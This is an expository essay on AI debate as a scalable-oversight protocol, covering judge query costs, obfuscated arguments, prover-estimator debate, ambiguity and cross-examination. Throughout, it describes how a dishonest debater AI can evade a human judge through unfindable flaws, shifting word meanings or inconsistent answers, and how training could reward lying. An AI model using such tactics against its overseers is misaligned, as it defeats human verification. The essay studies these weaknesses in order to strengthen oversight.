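Zhang and colleagues also try to describe what makes a check hard for a person. In their model, *c* rises with effort and expertise and falls with *cognitive load*, which is how much a person has to read and keep in mind, including any context. Splitting a review into smaller checks helps only if each check has a low enough load. In one example, a person has to verify the product of two 20 × 20 matrices. In the model, the error rate is about 6% for multiplying them directly, which is above the 5% target, and 3.3% for five quick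 randomised checks. Direct multiplication would also meet the target if its assumed load were halved.

These loads are invented for the example, and no people took part in the research. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that counting checks does not show how long a human review would take. They ran simulations in which one language model checked another, but without the random checks their theorems call for. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more than 90% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet argued for its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's false initial answers and 25% of its true ones, so a checker given questions that are too hard for it can evidently do worse than one that ignores the argument.

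### What the judge has to know already

In the 2023 model, a person answers each question from its text alone, so the text has to contain everything the person needs. The question length *l* therefore includes any necessary context. If a rater has to read 50 pages to decide whether a clause contradicts the rest of a contract, then *l* is 50 pages, and the judge's time grows accordingly. But the theorem still counts this as one query, and it does not require *l* to stay small as the task gets larger.

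Debate Query Complexity assumes that the judge already knows what each bit stands for and how the circuit is wired. When Bob, one of the debaters, gives the address of a gate, the judge has to know what kind of gate it is and where its two inputs come from. This is easy to work out if the circuit has a regular pattern, but in an irregular circuit with a trillion gates, somebody has to store the wiring and look it up. For an argument in ordinary language, the judge would need to know which claims are supposed to support which others.

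*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) includes this cost in its protocol, where a judge questions a single AI system and can return it to an earlier state between questions. For a general circuit, the judge must first read a description of the whole circuit. That is worthwhile if the judge will use the same circuit for many inputs, but the protocol would save much less if every question came with its own argument.

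They also measured how far a saving in queries turns into a saving in time. Their largest test had 2^26 (about 67 million) calls to a small image classifier. The judge needed a median of only 76 queries, almost 900,000 times fewer, but it still took an eighth as long as doing the computation directly. For tests with fewer than about seven million calls, checking took longer than doing the computation. Each query was a table lookup that took almost no time, so the judge spent most of its time on other work. If each query instead took a person one minute, 76 queries would take 76 minutes, while all 2^26 would take about 128 years. Counting queries is a good measure of the judge's effort when answering them takes far more effort than anything else and each is quick to understand, but not when most of the effort goes into following the argument.

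The judge's count excludes the debaters' work, which grows with the whole task. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able systems, at least one of which is truthful. If Bob can't or won't find the flaw, the judge still reads only a few dozen bits but may reach the wrong verdict.

In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise several of these problems. They ask whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts, and whether the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power. They also ask what happens when the judge is a language model, whose workings the debaters cannot exploit, and how many questions about human values a full debate would need.

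The open problems in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper are mostly about human judgment. One is whether the debaters could manage with only a rough idea of how a person would answer. Another is whether debate can still work if human judges are wrong about some questions, either a random selection or a limited number of arbitrary ones. A third is whether some form of debate can always give the honest debater an efficient way to win, even when the argument is too long for any human to check in full.

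## How many paths it takes when debaters cannot find the flaw

A judge can skip almost all of Alice's argument only if Bob steers the debate to the part that is wrong. In the 2018 theorem, Bob can always do this because the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Bob may be certain that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which of her claims to attack.

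### An error that neither debater can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, because some primality tests don't look for factors. No published method can find the factors in a practical amount of time.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers up to that root into two halves and claims that neither contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano, who used a version of this example in 2020, point out that Bob can only answer that one of the two claims must be false. If he could reliably say which, he could factor the number.

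Alice can keep halving the range, just as she did when counting primes. After about 1,024 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is a factor with one division. Bob has to guess in every round, so the chance that the debate reaches the factor is about one in 2^1,024. In practice, the judge will always find Alice's last claim true, and Alice will win. Yet every other premise holds. The steps are small, a false claim always has a false subclaim under it, and the judge can understand and decide the last claim without reading anything else.

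Bob could put forward his own argument, that a certain test shows the number isn't prime and a certain lemma shows the test is reliable. But Alice can give Bob's earlier reply, that one of these steps must be wrong and she doesn't know which. Whichever argument the judge examines, one debater says that the step is right and the other says that it has a small chance of being wrong. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, but so is almost every step in Alice's, and the judge would have to check an enormous number of steps to notice the difference.

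Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat a real debate. A judge might learn that experts find the proof about the test easy and factoring hard, and so conclude that the proof is much less likely to contain an unfound error. They worry more about cases where the honest and dishonest arguments look alike. They report that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every claim.

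The honest arguments were long too. Two argument trees that were less than half written out already had around 30 claims each, and the largest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96% confidence. A judge can hardly tell these apart, but if each of 30 necessary steps independently has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%.

A debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano explain that experts often know things through concepts and intuitions built up from experience. An argument that a layperson could follow can't use these, so it can be much longer than the expert's own reasoning and have a different structure. The expert's knowledge then doesn't help much in searching the argument for the mistake.

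### What debaters with limited computing power can support

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a class called MA. For these questions, a "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a checker who may toss coins can verify in polynomial time. MA is close to NP, and most computer scientists believe it is far smaller than PSPACE. In practice, the debaters need enough computing power to verify the whole argument, even if the judge doesn't read all of it.

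*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, describes how much more work is needed when the debaters cannot find the flaw. Suppose an AI system can solve a problem in 1,000 steps that are too hard for a person to judge, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that a person *can* judge, so the full argument has a million steps. If Bob knows which of the 1,000 hard steps is wrong, the debaters write out only that one in full, and 2,000 steps are enough. If neither debater knows, Bob has to go through all 1,000 expansions, and the debate no longer saves any steps.

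The post also describes a way for Bob to expose such an argument. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. Since he knows the answer, he can catch a copy that falsely claims to know it. This works only if Bob can make problems together with their answers, and the problems look just like the ones in Alice's argument. He can't always do this, and the post gives an example, based on a cryptographic hash function, where making such pairs is too hard.

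### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim. At each level, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his new probabilities for its subclaims imply. In the last round, it compares his probability with a human judgement. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses if she has it wrong.

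Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of them does, so he gives each range a 1% chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She could pick a range at random and say that 1% is too high. If a person could check the range, she would gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other, so on average she would gain nothing. Under the old rules Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument, but here Alice has to find one in Bob's probabilities, so she loses her advantage if neither can find anything.

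But Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob insists that exactly one is false and gives each a 1% chance of being the false one. This means he denies Alice's claim, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point. Alice can prove very little against him, and the protocol can't distinguish her from a dishonest debater with an obfuscated argument.

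Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument has stability *ρ* (rho) if small errors about the subclaims grow by at most a factor of *ρ* in the claim above, so a lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most one percentage point, his probability for the claim above is off by at most *ρ* points. In the example with 100 necessary subclaims, *ρ* is 100. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which also defined stability differently.

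The protocol rejects any argument that isn't stable enough, whether it is true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument, even if there are many unstable ones for the same conclusion. For example, a programmer could use many tests to argue that code works, so that the conclusion probably holds even if a few of the tests prove little.

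The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a false answer to a particular one. It establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10^89 for 99, so the theorem is useful only for arguments with a few subclaims at each level.

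Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving says if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against. If the two are similar, and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or the information she worked from, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. Bob may therefore find a harmful clause Alice deliberately put into a contract more easily than a mistake she doesn't know about.

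Barnes praised the mathematics in the same discussion, but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. As she understood the definition of stability at the time, it excluded every argument in which errors can build up, including proofs that need every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but the reward that the theorem guarantees an honest Alice can then be very small. It is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), which with five levels is about 1/4,000 if *ρ* is 4 and one in a trillion if *ρ* is 100, so her objection still stands in practice.

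### Letting Bob choose at random

The protocol that Li and colleagues propose works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate and is simpler. Bob doesn't give probabilities, and he doesn't have to know which subclaims are false.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her answer into *q* subclaims and says which of them are true. A simple rule, which everyone accepted beforehand, has to lead from these to her answer, or she loses.
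3. Bob calculates how sensitive the answer is to errors in the subclaims. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and Alice breaks that subclaim down in turn.
5. After *d* rounds, a person decides the last subclaim. Bob wins if the person disagrees with Alice about it, and Alice wins if not.

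The quantity in step 3 is called *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is the same *ρ* as in prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, Bob gives every subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn Alice's answer weighs at least 1 in total. He chooses the weights to make their sum over all subclaims as small as possible, and that sum is *ρ*. He then picks one subclaim at random, choosing each with probability equal to its weight divided by *ρ*. If Alice's answer is false, her errors weigh at least 1 in total, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

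In the earlier example of the 99 published papers, if Alice says that 66 support the assumption, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The total, *ρ*, is 66/17, or just under 4, and Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a paper that Alice is wrong about. If she says 50, a single error is enough to overturn the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and *ρ* is 50. If her claim requires all 99 subclaims to be true, *ρ* is 99. In general, *ρ* is 4 for a majority vote with two thirds in favour, and *q* for a conjunction, where every subclaim has to be true.

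These numbers are also roughly how many subclaims a checker would need to spot-check. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) describes a checker who looks up each item with probability equal to its weight, and so looks up *ρ* items on average. The checker would look up about four papers when Alice says 66, and all 50 when she says 50.

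Bob has to pick a false subclaim by luck at every level. If he picks one in the first round, Alice has to defend it with at least one false subclaim in the next, and he again has a chance of at least 1/*ρ* of picking one. His chance of picking a false subclaim at all *d* levels is therefore at least 1/*ρ^d*. One debate is usually far from enough, but Li and colleagues show that about *ρ^d* log *n* debates make the chance of missing a false answer very small, where *n* is the length of the question.

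With 99 subclaims under every claim and five levels, the tree has 99^5 leaves, or about 9.5 billion. If *ρ* is 4 at every level, *ρ^d* is 4^5 = 1,024, which is about nine million times smaller, before the logarithmic factor. The table shows how the number of debates depends on the kind of argument, if Alice uses the same kind at every level and makes as few errors as she can.

| Alice's argument at each level | *ρ* (rounded up) | *ρ*^5 | Debates for a 95% chance of catching her |
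|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers agree, and she says all 99 do | 2 | 32 | 95 |
| Most of 99 papers agree, and she says 66 do | 4 | 1,024 | about 3,070 |
| Most of 99 papers agree, and she says 50 do | 50 | 312.5 million | about 940 million |
| All 99 subclaims have to be true | 99 | 9.5 billion | about 28 billion |

In the last row, *ρ^d* equals *q^d*, the number of leaves, so the saving disappears. Reading the whole tree would be quicker, because Bob's random choices sometimes lead to a leaf the judge has already seen.

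Halving has the same problem. Each claim rests on only two subclaims, but both have to be right, so *ρ* is 2. The dispute over 1,024 transactions has ten levels, so *ρ^d* is also 1,024. If Bob couldn't count primes, he would need about a million debates to expose a single error in the count below 2^20. He could settle the count in 20 rounds only because he knew which half was wrong in each round.

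With a depth of log₂ *n*, a tree with *q* = 99 has about *n*^6.6 leaves, while the number of debates, *ρ^d*, is *n*² when *ρ* = 4. This is the polynomial gain that Li and colleagues describe, which is large but not exponential. If the depth grows in proportion to *n*, the tree is exponentially large, but so is the number of debates whenever *ρ* is a fixed number above 1. A judge with time to read 100 claims can follow one path down 33 levels. If Bob can't find the flaw, he might need more than eight billion such paths, even with *ρ* = 2.

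Li and colleagues do improve on prover-estimator debate in other ways. Their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which they expect to make training more stable. But their formula leaves out the work of checking that each of Alice's breakdowns is valid. They assume that a person can do this easily, but 3,070 five-round debates contain more than 15,000 breakdowns. Many debates would share the ones near the top.

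### Why no protocol can need far fewer checks

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose Bob is honest and helps the judge, both can see the entire tree, and *ρ* is at least 4 at each of the tree's five levels. To be right at least 95% of the time, Bob and the judge together must still make at least 922 queries to human judgement. The general bound is 0.9 × *ρ^d*, so the paper's protocol is within a small factor of the best possible.

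This bound requires every leaf to be a different question and treats human judgement as a black box, which the debaters can consult but not look inside. Other results in computer science avoid such limits by using the internal workings of a computation. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because it would essentially require reading the code that produces it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would allow better protocols.

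The bound counts Bob's queries together with the judge's, so it doesn't mean that a person has to answer 922 questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a debater "queries" human judgement by predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time. Bob could therefore do most of the searching himself. He could play thousands of practice debates against a copy of Alice, predict the human verdict at the end of each, and take the real debate to a leaf that he expects her to lose. This would work if he can recognise a false leaf and Alice breaks down her claims in the same way each time.

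The extreme version, which Li and colleagues mention in a footnote, is doubly-efficient debate, where the debaters do all of the roughly *q^d* work and a person answers one question. These are the costs of checking a single answer with *q* = 99, *d* = 5 and *ρ* = 4:

| How the debaters find the error | Subclaims that Alice answers | Leaves that a person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Bob knows where it is | 495 | 1 |
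| Bob picks paths at random, and a person judges each leaf | about 1.5 million | about 3,070 |
| Bob tries random paths in practice debates first | about 1.5 million | 1 |
| Alice writes out the whole tree and Bob searches it | about 9.6 billion | 1 |

The middle rows give a 95% chance of finding the error. The judge's effort can be tiny in three of the four cases, but only the first takes little effort from everyone. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, counts the bits that a judge reads in one debate in which Bob can find the error.

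### Which arguments are stable

How much this matters in practice depends on how many true conclusions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect *ρ* to be a small constant where people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law. Li and colleagues add that one should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and would collapse if a single judgement were wrong.

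That is reasonable for scientific evidence, but many of the claims that supervisors most want to check are conjunctions. A contract is safe to sign only if none of its clauses is harmful, and a program is secure only if none of its parts has a serious flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who drafted laws for New York State in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, unnoticed by the legislators who voted for them. A claim that none of 50,000 sentences contains such a phrase has a *ρ* of 50,000, and if Bob can't read the law any better than the legislators could, he would have to try sentences at random.

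Sometimes Alice can replace an unstable argument with a stable one. To show that a number is prime, she could claim that it has no factor in any of 100 ranges, which gives a *ρ* of 100. Or she could use the Miller–Rabin test, which checks the number against another number, called a base. A prime passes with every base, and a composite number passes with at most a quarter of them. If Alice claims that the number passes with every base, and passing with a majority is enough to show that it is prime, *ρ* is about 2. If she is lying, Bob has at least a three in four chance of catching her by picking a base at random. But this argument exists only because mathematicians discovered a test with that property.

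Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual careless answers. But it doesn't help with a chain of 99 necessary steps, because the chain still has 99 steps even if five people check each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that debaters supply computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would handle some of the longest conjunctions, but a contract or a research plan can also depend on many necessary judgements that nobody can formalise.

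Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes thinks it plausible that people in her experiments could have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thinks counterexamples are easy to find. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may translate well but have no compact argument for why a particular sentence means what it does. UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) needs a claim about stability in its safety case sketch but leaves the space for evidence blank.

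### Who pays for the repeated debates

If someone uses debate to check one important answer, all 3,070 debates have to be about that answer. At one minute per leaf, judging them would take a person about 51 hours. That is far less work than judging 9.5 billion leaves, but still much more than judging a single small claim.

Repetition also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If a person wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of the 3,070 debates, so the judge can't reject her answer because of one loss. Five other people could recheck each leaf she lost, which would take only about 150 more judgements. This would correct nearly all of the wrongful rejections if people make their mistakes independently.

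In training, the debates are spread over many questions, so no single answer has to go through thousands of them. Suppose developers run 100,000 debates on 100,000 different questions, and Alice gives a false answer to every one, with a flaw that neither debater can find. If Bob catches her once in 1,024 debates, she loses about 98 times, which gives a weak training signal in favour of honesty. If the arguments are conjunctions with 9.5 billion leaves each, she will almost certainly never lose, and training will reward her for lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same comparison for their own protocol. Developers using it need on the order of *ρ^d* debates to get a useful training signal, while in ordinary recursive debate with random choices they would need *q^d* debates to see Bob catch a single flaw.

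People don't have to judge all the training debates either. UK AISI's sketch uses a model to simulate human judges, so more debates require more computation but not more human time. People still have to provide enough judgements to build the simulator and test its accuracy. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training, but not systematic ones. Computing power is also limited. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but that these arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

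Training of this kind makes false answers rare on average, which is enough where a few mistakes do little harm. UK AISI proposes an extra check for a research paper that an AI agent has written and the developer wants to rely on. The developer trains a version of the model to assess the paper, holds a number of debates about it, and uses the paper only if it passes them all. The sketch doesn't specify how many debates to hold. If the paper contained an error that Bob could find only once in 1,024 debates, the paper would pass ten debates in a row 99% of the time.

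## Definitions the judge needs at the last claim

Even if Bob knows where Alice's mistake is and steers the debate to it, the judge still has to understand the claim at the end of the path. Premise 4 is that the effort this takes doesn't grow with the size of the tree. One reason it might grow is that the last step of an argument in an advanced subject can be a short sentence but still contain words that take weeks to learn.

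### Checking an inference without knowing the terms

Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018. They imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know most of the words, so the debate has to continue until it reaches an inference simple enough to check. By then, both debaters might accept these three statements:

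1. The free functor, which turns sets into groups, is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. Any forgetful functor is unique.
3. Any left adjoint is unique.

Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. Functors come from category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. A group is a set with an operation such as addition. A forgetful functor takes a group and keeps only the set. The free functor goes the other way and builds a group out of any set.

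The judge can decide this dispute without knowing any of that, by replacing the terms with nonsense words. If the blick is the left dax of the wug, there is only one wug, and it has only one left dax, then there is only one blick. Alice therefore loses, and she can't go back and reject statement 3 instead, because she began by saying where the *first* mistake was.

This kind of check works whenever the conclusion follows from the form of the argument alone. Proof-checking software does this without understanding any mathematics. But every word must keep one meaning throughout, which isn't guaranteed in this example. When mathematicians call a left adjoint unique, they mean that any two versions have the same structure, even if they consist of different objects. The several ways to build a free group give functors that differ only in this harmless way. If "unique" means "exactly one", Alice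 is right. Statement 2 also needs context, since rings have one forgetful functor that keeps only their addition and another that keeps only their multiplication. A judge working with nonsense words would notice neither problem. Irving and colleagues wondered whether a debater could make a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

In mathematics, Bob can at least answer with a more precise statement, because every term has an exact definition. Irving and colleagues accept that a judge can follow a debate about unfamiliar concepts if there is a mechanical procedure for using them, but they add that people constantly reason with complex concepts nobody can formalise. For example, a contract may require a supplier to use "best endeavours" to deliver on time. Whether three phone calls to a shipping company are enough depends on what the phrase means. If a nonsense word replaced it,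 the judge would have nothing to decide.

### A judge who doesn't know what energy is

In the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a summary of the company's safety research, two people disagreed about how much this matters. One commenter, "bhauth", described an inventor whose large box supposedly produces electricity forever. In a debate in front of their boss, a sceptic says that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss has never come across the idea. The inventor plugs something into the box and it works, which the boss finds very convincing.

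Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the post, answered that the sceptic can break the claim down: nothing creates or destroys energy, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no infinite source of energy, so it can't supply electricity forever. The inventor has to reject part of this, and the debate continues on that part alone. If the inventor rejects the conservation of energy, the sceptic can say that people have tested the principle many times, that the evidence strongly supports it and that scientists overwhelmingly accept it. Shah thought such a debate could get down to something fairly concrete quite quickly, such as the result of an experiment the boss could carry out. The boss would reach the right verdict without learning why perpetual motion is impossible, and Shah regards this as a main purpose of debate.

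The commenter replied that no practical number of experiments can support such a general conclusion unless the boss understands abstractions like potential energy and entropy. Without them, the boss would have to consider every type of machine separately. The boss might also ask "What is energy?" and not understand any explanation. The commenter added that the first statement isn't strictly correct, because of Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*². A boss who doesn't know what energy is can't tell whether this correction matters for the box.

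Shah didn't expect the gap between debaters and judge to be so large that the judge couldn't understand a concept even with unlimited time and explanation, and wanted developers to keep the gap fairly small. The commenter thought such gaps were common even between people. Shah answered that people who disagree get far less than unlimited time and explanation.

Shah is probably right that a patient judge could learn what energy is. But premise 4 is about the judge's effort, and unlimited explanation can require a lot of it. If the judge has to take a physics course before ruling on one sentence, the debate may lead to the right verdict without saving much of the judge's time. Shah's breakdown avoids the course by appealing to scientific consensus. Shah thought a debate without such appeals was probably still possible, but expected it to be larger and found it harder to describe. An AI system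 that has discovered something new can't appeal to scientific consensus about it, because none exists yet.

### A word with two meanings

Familiar words can also cause problems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people at OpenAI in late 2019 about tricky physics problems, judged by people unfamiliar with the concepts. At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the dishonest one could often dodge questions and change the subject. The researchers then had the debaters choose one claim in each round and argue only about that claim.

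This made another problem, which they call ambiguity, more obvious. A debater had only 250 characters for an argument, too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. Taking a small piece out of an argument also separates the piece from the surrounding text that showed what it meant.

One problem was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater (call her Alice) argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

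"Displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the volume of ice and air below it. Suppose an iceberg has 100 cm³ of ice, weighing 92 grams, around a 30 cm³ air bubble that is entirely under water. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing. The iceberg therefore pushes aside 92 cm³ of water both before the air escapes and after water has filled the hole.

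| Meaning of "displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice below the waterline | 62 cm³ | 92 cm³ | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ice and air below the waterline | 92 cm³ | 92 cm³ | No | Yes |

Alice needs a "yes" in both of the last two columns, and neither meaning gives her both. But if Bob disputes that the displacement increases, she can say she meant the ice alone. If he disputes that the water would spill over, she can say she meant the ice and the air. The judge rules on only one of these claims, and Alice can make either one true. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

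Bob can point out that Alice used the word differently a round earlier, but then he has to explain two meanings and two claims in a few words. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The judge can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters will be ambiguous too. If a word has only two meanings, Bob can ask which one Alice means. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" has several more meanings, depending for example on whether it includes the air that the iceberg pushes aside above the water. If the judge doesn't have time to read enough to rule out all but one meaning, Alice can still switch between those that remain.

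### A computer state too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues also describe a version of the problem that arises even when the wording is careful. When debaters halve a long computation, Alice states what is in the computer's memory at the midpoint and Bob disputes one of the halves. If the memory holds more than the judge could read in the whole debate, Alice can give only a rough description of each state, and a huge number of exact states may fit that description.

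Bob can choose which half to dispute in the first round because the starting state is known and Alice has committed to a particular final state. The midpoint that follows from the start must differ in at least one bit from the midpoint that would lead to her false final state. Bob asks Alice for that bit, and her answer determines which half he disputes.

A round or two later, the part of the computation in dispute both begins and ends with a rough description. Exponentially many exact midpoints may be consistent with some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many with some reading of the end, but none with both. One bit is no longer enough for Bob to tell which half is false, and he might need exponentially many questions to find out.

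### Questioning a saved copy

To solve this, Barnes and colleagues propose *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient now. Barnes told Filan (2021), the host of AXRP, that cross-examination was one of the things that made their version of debate feel much more promising.

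In the iceberg debate, Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says no, he disputes that the water would spill over. If it says yes, he disputes that the displacement increases. If it refuses to answer, he rephrases the question, and if it keeps refusing, he shows the judge that Alice is being evasive. If Alice later switches to the other meaning, he quotes the copy's answer.

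Barnes and colleagues give a simpler example with primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, there is only one, 7. Once a copy has said whether "between" includes 5, the opponent knows whether to attack the addition or the count.

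Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes from it. A debater can ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The quoted question and answer take the place of an ordinary argument. Each can have up to 200 characters, so an exchange adds at most 400 characters, or about 70 words, to the judge's reading.

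Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues worked out substitutes for saved copies in debates between humans. In one, if Alice answers a question about an earlier statement in a way that Bob didn't expect, the debaters return to the round of that statement and continue from there with her answer fixed. In another, which they hadn't tested, each debater has a partner who sees only the earlier part of the debate and can answer in the debater's place.

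Cross-examination also solves the problem of the huge memory, at least in theory. Bob asks copies of Alice from the start of the debate about single bits in single states. These copies don't know which half is in dispute. If they usually give the same answer about each bit, Alice has effectively committed herself to a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. Bob steers the debate to a step where this record is wrong. A single step involves only a few bits, so the judge can read them. If Alice now gives a different value for one of them, Bob shows the judge the copies' answers.

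### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination expands the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which most computer scientists believe is larger. Every "yes" answer to a question in NEXP has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

For example, suppose a short rule describes a map with 2^1000 regions, and Alice claims it can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The proof is a list of every region's colour, which nobody could store. If Bob questioned Alice directly, she could say that one region is red and then pick a different colour for any neighbour he asked about.

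Separate copies of Alice can't coordinate their answers like this. Bob asks one copy for the colour of a region and another for the colour of its neighbour. If no valid colouring exists, the copies must either give some pair of neighbours the same colour or contradict each other on some region. The judge only has to read the two questions and the two answers.

Computer scientists had already shown that a judge can decide any problem in NEXP by questioning two witnesses who can't communicate with each other. That proof turns the question into algebra, which isn't possible if some steps depend on a person's judgement. Cross-examination works even when human judgement is a black box.

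Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same word for a different procedure, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one of them. That also prevents her from changing her story. With saved copies, she is committed to an answer to every question Bob might ask, but the debaters only write down the answers they need.

### What cross-examination can't fix

A copy can tell Bob what Alice means, but not where she is wrong. In the factoring debate about RSA-2048, each of Alice's claims about a range of numbers is clear, but Bob still doesn't know which is false. To win the debate about the map, he may have to find one bad pair of neighbours among 2^1000 regions. The NEXP result assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power. Without it, debate is still limited to the class MA, as Barnes and Christiano concluded.

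Bob also has to predict what the copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume that he can, because he and Alice are copies of the same model and so each knows everything the other knows. A commenter on their write-up doubted this, arguing that two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

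Asking the same question ten times makes a liar easier to catch, but it also puts honest debaters at risk. If Alice's copies choose between two meanings at random, ten answers will almost certainly include both. If they choose one meaning 90% of the time, ten answers will include both about 65% of the time. But if an honest debater's copies misunderstand a question 1% of the time, Bob has about a 10% chance of getting a bad answer to show the judge. Another commenter pointed out that a dishonest debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even honest answers would probably differ.

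Training may also be unstable. A dishonest Alice wants her copies to agree while remaining unpredictable to Bob, who is also a copy of her. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they play different moves, and they can't agree on a move in secret. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that all the players would stick to. If they are right, debaters in training might keep changing their tactics instead of settling on honesty.

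Prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to handle flaws that neither debater can find, doesn't include cross-examination or even counterarguments. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as an open problem how to bring them back without losing the protocol's protection against obfuscated arguments. UK AISI considers all existing debate protocols insufficient in some way.

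### How many definitions the judge might have to read

After a copy explains what Alice means by a word, the judge still has to understand the explanation. "The volume of ice and air below the waterline" is easy to follow, but "the left adjoint of the forgetful functor" contains two more terms that need definitions.

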